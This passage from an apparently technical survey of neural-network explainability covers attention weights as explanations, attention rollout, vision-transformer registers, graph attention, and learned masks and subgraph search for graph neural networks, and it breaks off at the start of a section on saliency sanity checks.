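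Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed their own tests. They first trained the LSTM with equal weights on all words, to see whether it needed attention. On two news datasets the accuracy measure (F1, which combines precision and recall) fell by less than 0.01. They dropped those datasets, since attention can hardly explain a model that does about as well without it. Next they retrained the normal model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights were surprisingly stable on short film-review sentences (SST) but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the substitutes found for those patients are less impressive.

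They also trained an adversary, a single model that had to imitate the original's predictions on every text while keeping its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. This was harder than searching separately for each text, but it worked. On IMDb, one adversary had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, with an average difference in weights of 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. This result supports Jain and Wallace more than the paper's title suggests.

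Finally, they gave the various weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, and trained it to predict the label with those weights fixed.

| Dataset | LSTM with learned attention | LSTM with equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
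| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with equal weights on all four datasets. The adversary's weights helped just as much on anemia and less on diabetes, but they made the network worse on the film reviews in IMDb and SST. So ordinary training does lead attention to words that carry information about the label. That result does not show that the weights explain the LSTM's predictions. The adversary's predictions also passed through its attention weights, and they were good on film reviews, where the same weights made the simple network worse.

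Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim. They ignored the encoder and checked only whether the weights rank the states that enter the attention layer by importance. In trained classifiers with five or ten classes, they set weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In models that weighted whole sentences, neither removing the top-weighted sentence nor removing a random one changed the predicted class in roughly 84 to 90% of documents. Redundancy must be part of the reason, as with the two dogs, since a document may contain several sentences about sport.

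They therefore removed states one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, until the predicted class changed. Ranking by attention usually required fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight did better. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. The comparison favours gradients somewhat, since they are computed from the decision being tested, while a large attention weight may mark evidence for another class. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits what Jain and Wallace had found.

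Most of this evidence came from classifying single texts. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues argued that single-text classifiers barely use attention in the usual sense. The query in these models is a fixed list of numbers, the same for every text, so the layer only scales each word's contribution up or down. In tasks with two texts, the query for one comes from the other. The researchers retrained models with equal attention weights and measured how much performance dropped.

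| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb), % correct | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), % correct | 75.7 | 33.9 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN), % correct | 63.4 | 32.6 |
| Translation (Multi30k), BLEU score | 31.3 | 20.9 |

The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. In their SNLI model, the second sentence reaches the classifier only through the attention weights. With equal weights, the classifier never receives that sentence and has to guess among three answers, which explains the 33.9%. This proves that the design needs attention, but not that the weights rank the words correctly. Their removal test provides better evidence. Removing the top-weighted word changed the output substantially in translation and in tasks with two texts, but only a little in single-text classification.

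They also asked people whether the three top-weighted words were relevant to the prediction. For film reviews, people said yes in 84% of cases with the original weights, but in only 12% after the researchers shuffled them. Shuffling lowered the model's accuracy on the reviews from 91% to 84%. On a set of simple questions about stories, it lowered accuracy from 98% to 24%. The original film-review weights were therefore highly plausible to people but made little difference to the model's answers.

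Nobody in this exchange overturned the finding that attention over the states of a recurrent network ranks the input words poorly. The stronger claim, that substitute weights for single texts refute attention as an explanation, did not hold up as first argued, though the trained adversary supported part of it. It still makes sense to check first whether the model does worse with equal weights, and to trust the weights more when there has been little mixing between words before the attention layer, which is far from true of transformers.

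### Many heads, many layers

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention step with their own queries, keys and values. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) trained a small transformer with six layers of eight heads, so each sentence produced 48 tables of weights. The model had to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets", where the verb must agree with "key". A special classification token collected the information for the prediction.

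With the heads averaged, the rank correlation between the classification token's weights and the effect of blanking out each word was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. By the upper layers, every position contains information from the whole sentence, so the weight on the position of "cabinets" no longer reflects attention to that word alone.

Attention rollout traces the blend back to the input. Each layer of a transformer adds the result of attention to what was already there, so Abnar and Zuidema count half of each position's new state as its old state. With $W_l$ as the table of weights in layer $l$ and $I$ as the table that maps each position to itself, the rollout is

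$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

As in CAGE, the product adds up all the routes, here from an input word to the top layer. In an example with two positions and two layers, the position of "acting" puts 0.8 of its first-layer weight on "superb" and 0.2 on itself, which become 0.4 and 0.6 after the adjustment. In the second layer, it puts 0.1 on "superb" and 0.9 on itself, which become 0.05 and 0.95. If "superb" keeps 0.8 of its own content in the first layer, the rollout from "acting" to "superb" is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42, compared with a raw weight of 0.1 in the top layer.

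A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each token to the top layer. It is much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema calculate that the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

In the last layer, rollout raised attention's correlation with the results of blanking out words from 0.29 to 0.71, and flow raised it to 0.70. Both methods helped little on a larger pretrained model for film-review sentiment, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They may have done better on verb agreement because it is an easy case, in which one word determines the answer.

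Rollout uses only the attention weights, so the "acting" and "superb" problem from the first table remains. It also ignores what the network computes between attention layers. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) points out that the formula doesn't refer to the class either. If a picture shows a dog and a cat, rollout gives the same heatmap for "dog" as for "cat".

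Their method keeps the multiplication through the layers but changes what goes into it. For the class under explanation, it computes the gradient $\nabla A_l$ of the class score with respect to every attention weight, and a relevance $R_l$ for every weight by a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. It multiplies the two, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads:

$$\bar{A}_l = I + \text{mean over heads of } \max(0,\; \nabla A_l \odot R_l)$$

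A head that does not affect the class now contributes nothing to the heatmap, however large its attention weights. Chefer and colleagues tested the method on a vision transformer with ImageNet pictures. They masked pixels in order of score and averaged the model's accuracy over masked shares from 10% to 90%. They also measured how well each heatmap overlapped with the object's outline.

| Method | Accuracy, highest scores masked first (lower is better) | Accuracy, lowest scores masked first (higher is better) | Overlap with the object |
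| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

The lead over rollout is widest on overlap, which rewards plausibility, and is one to three points on the masking tests. Applying the weighting to the last layer alone and skipping the multiplication raised the first column only to 18.01, so most of the gain came from the gradients and relevance rather than from tracing routes. On film reviews, the method's scores also matched human-marked passages better than the alternatives did.

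Both lines of work continue. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) says that an attention map is not automatically an explanation, and describes how the same team extended its method to models that combine images with text. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but states that its "information flow" is what the rollout formula encodes, not the exact path of the model's internal states.

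### Weight on empty sky and filler words

Even a perfect account of the routes information takes through a model is hard to interpret if the model stores information in unexpected places. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported bright specks in the attention maps of large vision transformers, often on plain background such as empty sky. The specks coincided with patches whose internal states had norms roughly ten times as large as those of other patches. In DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, 2.37% of patches had these large norms. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

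To find out what these patches contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the state of a single patch. The classifiers recovered the patch's position in the picture 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches, but only 22.8% of the time for high-norm patches. High-norm patches were also worse for reconstructing the pixels, but far better for recognising the whole picture. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier was 79.1% accurate using one high-norm patch, compared with 17.1% using one ordinary patch. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model learns to detect patches that add nothing to their neighbours, discards their content, and uses the space for information about the whole image.

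If that account is right, the attention map correctly shows that later layers draw on those positions. The mistake is to overlay the weights on the photograph as if those positions still represented the sky they originally covered.

The remedy was to give the model extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image. After training with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared and the maps became smooth. The registers also affected a method that uses the model's internal features to find objects without labels. On PASCAL VOC 2007, its score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with a model trained on labels. With a third model, trained on captions, the score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, although the high-norm patches had disappeared there too.

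*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) connects these high-norm patches to the "attention sinks" that Xiao and colleagues had described in language models. Attention sinks are tokens with a large norm that receive far more attention than their content warrants. The usual example is the first token of a sequence. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head still has to put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant. The 2025 paper also removes the need for retraining, by finding the neurons that create the high-norm patches and editing their activity in an already trained model.

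How common the problem is depends partly on how it is defined. Darcet and colleagues picked a cutoff by eye at the point where the norms split into two groups. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which compares several architectures, treats patches with the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers. That rule finds outliers in any model, so one has to check what those patches contain before calling them a defect.

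In text generators, token position also distorts attention-based explanations. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the first tokens are available to far more positions than the last ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that, without a correction, rollout and flow would both favour the start of the text.

### Attention between the nodes of a graph

A graph attention network (GAT) replaces the plain sum of messages with a weighted average of a node's neighbours. The weight on an edge would seem to be a ready-made explanation, but Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that it can express surprisingly little. A GAT scores neighbour $j$ for node $i$ as

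$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a_1 \cdot W h_i + a_2 \cdot W h_j\big)$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the nodes' states, training sets $W$, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and LeakyReLU is a function that always rises with its input. The first term is the same for all neighbours of $i$. Their order therefore depends only on the second term, in which $i$ does not appear. Suppose the second term for the nodes of the four-node graph equals their starting numbers, 1 for A, 2 for B, 0 for C and 5 for D. Then every node that has both A and B as neighbours must rank B above A, and D comes first wherever it is a neighbour. Node $i$ can make the weights more or less even, but it cannot change their order.

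Brody and colleagues call this static attention. It resembles the fixed query of the single-text classifiers and affects explanations in a similar way. A large weight on D may show only that D ranks high for every node, not that it has any special bearing on the node whose prediction needs explaining. Using several heads helps only a little, because each head ranks nodes in its own fixed order.

*How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* uses a simple task to show that a GAT attention head cannot rank the same neighbours differently for different nodes. One row of nodes holds letters paired with numbers, another row holds only letters, and the model must predict the number that belongs to each letter in the second row. A GAT with one head could not learn even the training examples. With eight heads it learned them but did poorly on new ones. GATv2 removes the limit by applying the attention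 vector $a$ after the LeakyReLU instead of before it. With one head, it reached 100% accuracy on both training and new examples, even with 100 letters.

GATv2 removes the fixed order, but each edge still has a separate weight in every round of message passing, and an explanation has to combine them. Many studies averaged them. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) proposes GATT, which instead unrolls the rounds into a computation tree. The root is the node under explanation, its children are the nodes it draws on in the last round, their children are the nodes they draw on in the round before, and so on. An edge can occur in the tree several times. GATT multiplies its weight at each occurrence by the weights on the path to the root, then adds up the products.

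Suppose that in each of two rounds, node A gives attention weights of 0.5 to itself, 0.2 to B and 0.3 to C, and C gives 0.9 to D. Averaging over the rounds scores the edge from D to C at 0.9 and the edge from C to A at 0.3. But D's information reaches A only through C, so GATT scores the D–C edge at 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The C–A edge occurs twice, directly below the root and below A's copy of itself, so GATT scores it at 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 and ranks it above the D–C edge, whereas averaging ranks it below.

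GATT is essentially rollout with the credit assigned to edges instead of nodes. In tests of GAT and GATv2 on seven real-world datasets, it gave more faithful scores than averaging the attention weights, and this also held for models with several heads. It shares a limitation with rollout, since it multiplies weights without accounting for the messages they scale.

### Learning which heads to use

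Work on large language models has mostly stopped treating raw attention weights as a measure of importance. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why models sometimes produce a word after being told not to use it. In the cases where the model had the strongest tendency to produce the forbidden word, attention to the instruction was similar in failures and successes. The share on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal that does not directly indicate what information the model uses. These figures are averages over heads and layers, though, so they could hide a difference confined to a few heads.

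Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, treat the averaging itself as the mistake. They show a model answering a question about the shortest field goal in a football match. One head put its weight on the distances 27, 21 and 25, which were the numbers the answer used, while two others highlighted seemingly unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. The score of a piece of text $i$ is

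$$\tau_i = \sum_{\text{layers } l} \; \sum_{\text{heads } h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(i)$$

where $a_{lh}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the piece, averaged over the generated tokens, and $\theta_{lh}$ is the learned coefficient of that head.

To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take 2,000 example texts and hide a random half of the tokens in each 32 times, recording how probable the original answer remains each time. They then adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible tokens predict those probabilities as well as possible. Suppose one head puts 0.6 of its weight on the sentence with the answer, and another routinely puts 0.9 on the opening sentence. With a plain average of the two heads, the opening sentence scores 0.45 and the answer sentence 0.3. If hiding the opening sentence doesn't change the answer's probability across the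 examples, the second head's coefficient shrinks towards zero and the answer sentence ranks first.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights, which fast implementations do not store. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. It predicted the effect of removing text better than gradients or averaged attention did, and averaged attention was especially poor on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 roughly matched a method that fits a new linear model to each text, which takes at least 32 forward passes per text. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the specific task, so a head's usefulness seems fairly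 stable across texts.

Removing the passages that AT2 scored lowest also improved the models' answers on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two passages mixed in with irrelevant ones.

AT2 shows that attention weights contain usable information about influence, which the 2019 debate had left open. But its scores are both trained and tested by removing text, so they are faithful only in that sense. Like any method that sums separate scores, AT2 also misses sentences that matter only together. And an attention head gathers information for all the words the model is considering. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 and then writes "cat", the weights will also highlight the evidence for "dog".

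## Learned masks and subgraph search

AT2 hides random parts of many texts to learn which attention heads to rely on. Other methods hide parts of the input to find a small part that is enough for the model to reach the same prediction, and present that part as the explanation. Trying every part is impractical for all but tiny inputs, since even a molecule with 20 bonds has about a million subsets of bonds. Each method therefore takes a shortcut, which affects the parts it picks.

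### How GNNExplainer finds a subgraph

GNNExplainer starts from a goal in information theory. Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph $G_S$, up to a set size, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the GNN gives one class all the probability. The first term is fixed because the GNN is already trained, so the best subgraph is the one that gives the least uncertain prediction. But that prediction could be a different class from the one being explained. To explain why the GNN predicted class $\hat y$, Ying and colleagues instead minimise the cross-entropy, $-\log P(\hat y \mid G_S)$, which is small only when $\hat y$ is likely.

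Gradient descent needs quantities that vary smoothly, so GNNExplainer multiplies each edge's weight by a mask value $\omega_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. In theory, this value is the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation, and the method should average the GNN's output over many graphs drawn with those probabilities. In practice, it runs the GNN once on a graph with fractional edges, which can give a different result. In the four-node graph from earlier sections, node A ends at 14 with the edge A–C and at 6 without it, an average of 10, but it ends at 9.75 with A–C at half strength. The mathematical justification for replacing the average with a single run requires the model to be convex, which neural networks are not. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the finding that the results are often good anyway.

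With two penalties added, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\log P(\hat y \mid A \odot \omega) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i,j} \omega_{ij} \;+\; \beta\, \bar H(\omega)$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix. The $\alpha$ term adds a cost for every edge kept. The $\beta$ term is the average entropy of the mask values, and it discourages values in the middle: 0.5 costs 0.69, 0.9 costs 0.33, and 0 or 1 costs nothing. The mask starts from random values, and gradient descent adjusts it over 100 to 300 steps. GNNExplainer then drops the edges with low values. It uses the highest threshold that still leaves an explanation of a chosen size, which Ying and colleagues set to 10 for real data and to the size of the correct answer for artificial data.

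A second mask selects node features. GNNExplainer replaces masked features with values drawn from the data rather than with zeros, because a feature can matter to the GNN even when its value is zero, and setting it to zero could hide its importance.

### Why evidence against a class disappears

For example, a GNN with one round of messages might add up the contributions of a node's three neighbours (+2, +1 and −1.5) and convert the sum $z$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

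| Neighbours kept | Sum | Probability of the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| +2 and +1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| +2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The best mask drops the third neighbour, which raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.95. If a fourth neighbour contributed nothing, the size penalty would push its mask value to 0 as well, so a neighbour that counts against the class would look the same as an irrelevant one. The neighbours at +2 and +1 also look alike, because both get mask values near 1. The gradients of $z$ would differ for all four neighbours, at 2, 1, −1.5 and 0.

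He, Rafiey and colleagues prove in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* that this holds for any linear GNN with one layer and two classes: mutual information is highest when the mask keeps exactly the edges with positive contributions. For deeper GNNs, they prove that if raising an edge's weight increases the class score at every value between 0 and 1, the best mask value for that edge is 1, and if raising it always lowers the score, the best value is 0. In both cases, GNNExplainer's mask depends on the sign of the edge gradient but not its size. In the four-node graph, no edge ever lowers A's number. If a higher number meant a more likely class, GNNExplainer without penalties would keep the whole graph, although the gradient is 9 for A–C and only 2 for B–C.

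The size penalty therefore has a large influence on which edges are selected. He, Rafiey and colleagues also work out how the two penalties interact. Mask values start at about 0.5 on average, where the entropy penalty has no slope. The first step raises a value if the edge reduces the cross-entropy by more than $\alpha$ per unit of weight, and lowers it otherwise. After that, the entropy penalty pushes the value further in the same direction.

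To check the theory, they trained a one-layer linear GNN to tell whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. They compared GNNExplainer's masks with a simple rule that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for masks that match up to scale, was 0.998. This near-perfect match is unsurprising because they had switched off the entropy penalty and reduced the size penalty to stay close to the theory. In the same experiment, they tried to recover the missing counter-evidence by running GNNExplainer again with the other class as the target and subtracting the second mask from the first. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.974 to the raw gradients.

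The match was looser, with a cosine similarity of 0.847, in a four-layer GNN that predicted a node's distance from the nearest infected node. Masks without negative values tend to have high cosine similarities even when they are unrelated. For example, a mask of random numbers between 0 and 1 has an average similarity of about 0.61 to a mask that marks half of a large graph's edges.

He, Rafiey and colleagues then trained three popular types of GNN, with one to five layers, on eight real datasets. They varied each edge's weight from 1 to 0 and checked whether its gradient changed sign, which would break the theorem's condition. Only a small percentage of gradients changed sign when the GNNs classified nodes, but almost all did when they classified whole graphs, such as molecules. GNNExplainer's masks still resembled the positive-gradient rule for whole graphs, but the theorem does not explain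 why. The theorem also treats each edge separately, whereas GNNExplainer adjusts all edges at once.

Their other main result, covered in the section on gradients, is that gradients and removal agree in a linear GNN once each round of messages has its own copy of every edge weight. In the four-node graph, the gradient of 9 for A–C splits into 1 for the first round's copy and 8 for the second's, and removing either copy alone lowers A's number by exactly that copy's gradient. In nonlinear GNNs, gradients and removal agree only approximately. They agree on average if each ReLU is active independently and with the same probability. This is a strong assumption, but in the infection experiment the two scores were very similar in all four layers.

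Scores for each round can also be chained into paths. An exact search for the most relevant path found the true route of infection in 99.1% of cases, compared with 91.1% for an earlier approximation.

### One explainer for many graphs

GNNExplainer learns a new mask for every prediction. PGExplainer, introduced by Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead trains a small neural network to produce the masks. This network takes the GNN's final states for the two nodes of an edge and outputs a number $w_{ij}$ for that edge. When the GNN classifies nodes, the small network also receives the state of the node whose prediction is being explained, because an edge can matter for one node but not another.

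During training, PGExplainer draws random masks:

$$\omega_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \varepsilon - \log(1-\varepsilon) + w_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the function used above to convert sums into probabilities, and $\tau$ is the temperature. At a temperature near zero, almost every mask value is close to 0 or 1, and an edge with $w_{ij} = 1$ is kept 73% of the time. At higher temperatures, the values are fractional. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the same edge gets a mask value of 0.55 at a temperature of 5 and 0.62 at a temperature of 2. Luo and colleagues lowered the temperature from 5 to 2 during training, because near-discrete masks can make the small network harder to train.

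Their loss compares the masked graph's class probabilities with the original ones, so it no longer rewards raising the probability from 0.82 to 0.95. But it can miss neighbours whose effects nearly cancel out, like the +1 and −1.5 in the example with three neighbours. Keeping only the +2 gives 0.88, which is close enough to 0.82 that a modest size penalty would remove the other two.

Explaining a new graph takes one pass through the small network. Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer, not counting training time.

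He, Jenne and colleagues (2025), in *Machines and Mathematical Mutations*, used PGExplainer for research in pure mathematics. They trained a GNN to sort about 70,000 quivers, a kind of directed graph, into six types, and then trained PGExplainer on 1,000 of them. For quivers of type D, PGExplainer highlighted the four patterns that a mathematician had published in 2010. For a related type, the researchers combined several ways of examining the GNN, arrived at a conjecture and proved it, then learned that an equivalent theorem had appeared in 2011. Because they proved the conjecture, an unfaithful mask could have wasted their time but not led them to a false conclusion. The researchers also note that PGExplainer has a mixed record in comparisons of explainers.

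### Scoring whole subgraphs

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which removes whole nodes and their edges instead of using fractional edges. It starts with the full graph and removes one node at a time. If a removal splits the graph, it keeps only the largest piece. The possible sequences of removals form a tree, which SubgraphX explores with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. On each of 20 passes down the tree, the search favours removals that have led to high scores or that it has rarely tried. A pass ends once the subgraph is small enough, and the highest-scoring final subgraph becomes the explanation.

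The score is a Shapley value. The whole subgraph counts as one player, and every other node close enough to exchange messages with it counts as another. SubgraphX draws 100 random sets of the other nodes and averages how much the predicted probability rises when the subgraph is added. Suppose a molecule has two toxic groups close together, of three atoms each, and either complete group is enough for the label. A subgraph with both groups has a Shapley value of 1, while a subgraph with only one has 0.75. The other group's atoms count as separate players, and in a quarter of the possible orders all three are added before the subgraph, which then contributes nothing.

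Yuan and colleagues timed the methods on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each:

| Method | Time per molecule | Training beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | none |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | none |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s | 362 s |

At these speeds, PGExplainer takes less total time than SubgraphX when there are at least five molecules to explain, and less than GNNExplainer when there are at least 23. Computing the Shapley values exactly would have taken SubgraphX more than ten hours. Even with sampling, the search considers only 12 nodes for removal at each step. In a separate experiment, trying well-connected nodes first cut the time from 107 to 22 seconds, but the explanations did slightly worse in a removal test.

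Scoring a subgraph as a unit captures effects that separate edge scores miss. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, give the example of a nitro group, whose bonds together matter far more than the sum of their separate scores. Their method, SeeExplainer, divides the graph into clusters and measures how much the output drops when each cluster is removed, which takes much less computation than a tree search. However, the clusters depend only on how densely the nodes are connected, so atoms that affect the GNN's output jointly may be split between two clusters.

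### The same search in images and text

Learned masks appeared in image classification two years before GNNExplainer. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a mask value $m$, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it. They look for the smallest deletion that makes the class score $f_c$ collapse:

$$\min_m\; \lambda \sum_u (1 - m_u) + f_c(\text{image masked by } m)$$

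They also describe the reverse problem of finding the smallest region that preserves the score. GNNExplainer solves this problem for graphs. The two problems can have different answers. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the label, keeping one preserves the score, but destroying the score requires deleting both.

If deleting a pixel means multiplying it by zero, the derivative of the score with respect to the mask, taken at the intact image, is gradient times input. Learning a mask repeats this kind of calculation 300 times, each time on a slightly altered image.

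Fong and Vedaldi tried replacing deleted pixels with a constant colour, with noise or with a blurred copy. The optimisation readily exploited flaws in the network. In one picture, the mask left a pole in place and drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky, which lowered the score just as well. Blurring reduced the problem because it creates fewer sharp edges. They also used a coarse 28 × 28 mask, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, and shifted the image slightly at random so that the mask could not depend on exact pixel positions. The resulting masks still worked when the researchers simplified them and replaced the blur with a constant colour or noise.

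One of these masks covered the spoon in a picture labelled "chocolate sauce" instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring the spoon and the jar separately by hand confirmed that the spoon affected the classifier's output more, probably because the training pictures for that label contained more spoons than jars.

For text, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues developed DiffMask, which masks as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output within a set distance of the original (*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, 2020). They consider a model that reads a string of digits and decides whether it contains more 8s than 1s. An exact search for the smallest sufficient input returns a single 8, which produces the same answer. But the model was more than 99% accurate, so it must have counted all the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias, because the search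 uses the final answer to discard evidence that the model needed to reach it.

DiffMask trains small classifiers on many texts. They use the model's internal states up to a chosen layer to decide which tokens to mask. In the digit task, the classifiers had no basis for dropping anything when they saw only the first layer's states. With one more layer, they could drop every digit except the 8s and 1s. In a 24-layer question-answering model, they could drop an irrelevant hotel name only after 13 to 16 layers.

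The same research group tested this idea on graphs in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020). Their method, GraphMask, learns which edges can be dropped in each round of messages. The test task was to decide which of two edge colours was more common. GNNExplainer marked only edges of those colours, but it found just 16.8% of them. GraphMask found all of them, with 98.8% precision. When its masks were fitted separately to each graph, GraphMask found only 26.2%, which is good evidence that learning across many graphs prevents hindsight bias. PGExplainer also learns across graphs, but it uses the GNN's final states, which may already reflect the answer.

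"Masked" has a different meaning in each of these methods:

| Method | What it masks | What takes its place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fong and Vedaldi | Pixels | A constant colour, noise or a blurred copy |
| DiffMask | Tokens | One learned vector, the same for every token |
| GNNExplainer | Edges and node features | A weakened or absent message; feature values drawn from the data |
| GraphMask | Edges in a single round | A learned message |
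| SubgraphX | Nodes | Features set to zero, with the edges left in place |

The image model may have seen inputs like a half-masked picture, since blurred photographs exist, but a learned vector corresponds to no word and a bond at 40% strength corresponds to no molecule. Setting a node's features to zero while keeping its edges preserves the graph's structure, but the input may still be unfamiliar. In two of the artificial datasets that Yuan and colleagues used, every node's features are all ones, so the GNN had never processed a node whose features were all zeros.

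### Where masks break

An edge with a low mask value can still affect the prediction. If the value is 0.1, the edge still carries a tenth of its message, and later layers can amplify it. GNNExplainer then deletes that edge when it applies its threshold, but its optimisation does not ensure that the GNN makes the same prediction on the remaining graph. DiffMask and GraphMask avoid this problem by using a distribution that produces exact zeros during training. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) found that picking edges at random was often as faithful as using an established graph explainer.

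Penalties and random starting values can also decide the result. Suppose the output is $\min(1, \omega_1 + \omega_2)$, where $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the mask values of two cues, so either cue alone is enough. Mask values of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 all give the full output with the same total mask size. The entropy penalty rules out the even split, and the starting values determine which cue the mask keeps. A user who ran the method once would see one cue and not know that the other works equally well. Running it from several starting points would reveal the tie.

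Gradient descent can also miss the best mask. De Cao and colleagues took film-review sentences short enough for an exact search to find the best mask, and used gradient descent to fit a separate mask to each. It found an optimal mask for only 33% of them.

Finally, an explanation may be a connected subgraph because of the method rather than the GNN. Ying and colleagues say that GNNExplainer's explanations of a node tend to be connected, because an edge with no route to the node cannot affect its prediction. But their procedure also keeps only one connected piece after thresholding, which they justify by saying that the correct answers in their datasets are connected. Luo and colleagues offer an optional penalty that favours edges with a shared node, but they left it out of their main comparisons. SubgraphX considers only connected subgraphs, because Yuan and colleagues find disconnected nodes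 hard to understand. If a molecule has toxic groups at opposite ends, SubgraphX must either leave one out or include the atoms between them, whether or not the GNN used those atoms.

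## Explanations that do not track the model

An explanation should change when the model works differently and stay the same when it does not. SubgraphX's preference for connected subgraphs is a mild failure of this kind. In more serious cases, a heatmap barely changes after researchers replace a network's trained weights with random numbers, or changes completely between two runs on the same picture.

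### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two randomisation tests. For the weight test, they computed a saliency map, replaced some of the network's weights with random ones, and computed the map again. In one version they randomised layer after layer, from the output layer down, until no trained weights remained. In another they randomised one layer at a time, keeping the trained weights in the others.

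The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can only memorise these labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If its saliency map for an image resembles the map from a network trained on the correct labels, the map does not show how images relate to their labels.

The tests covered Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

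| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
| --- | --- |
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changes clearly |
| Guided backpropagation, alone or multiplied by Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes, even with no trained weights left |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The map looks similar, but the signs of the scores change |

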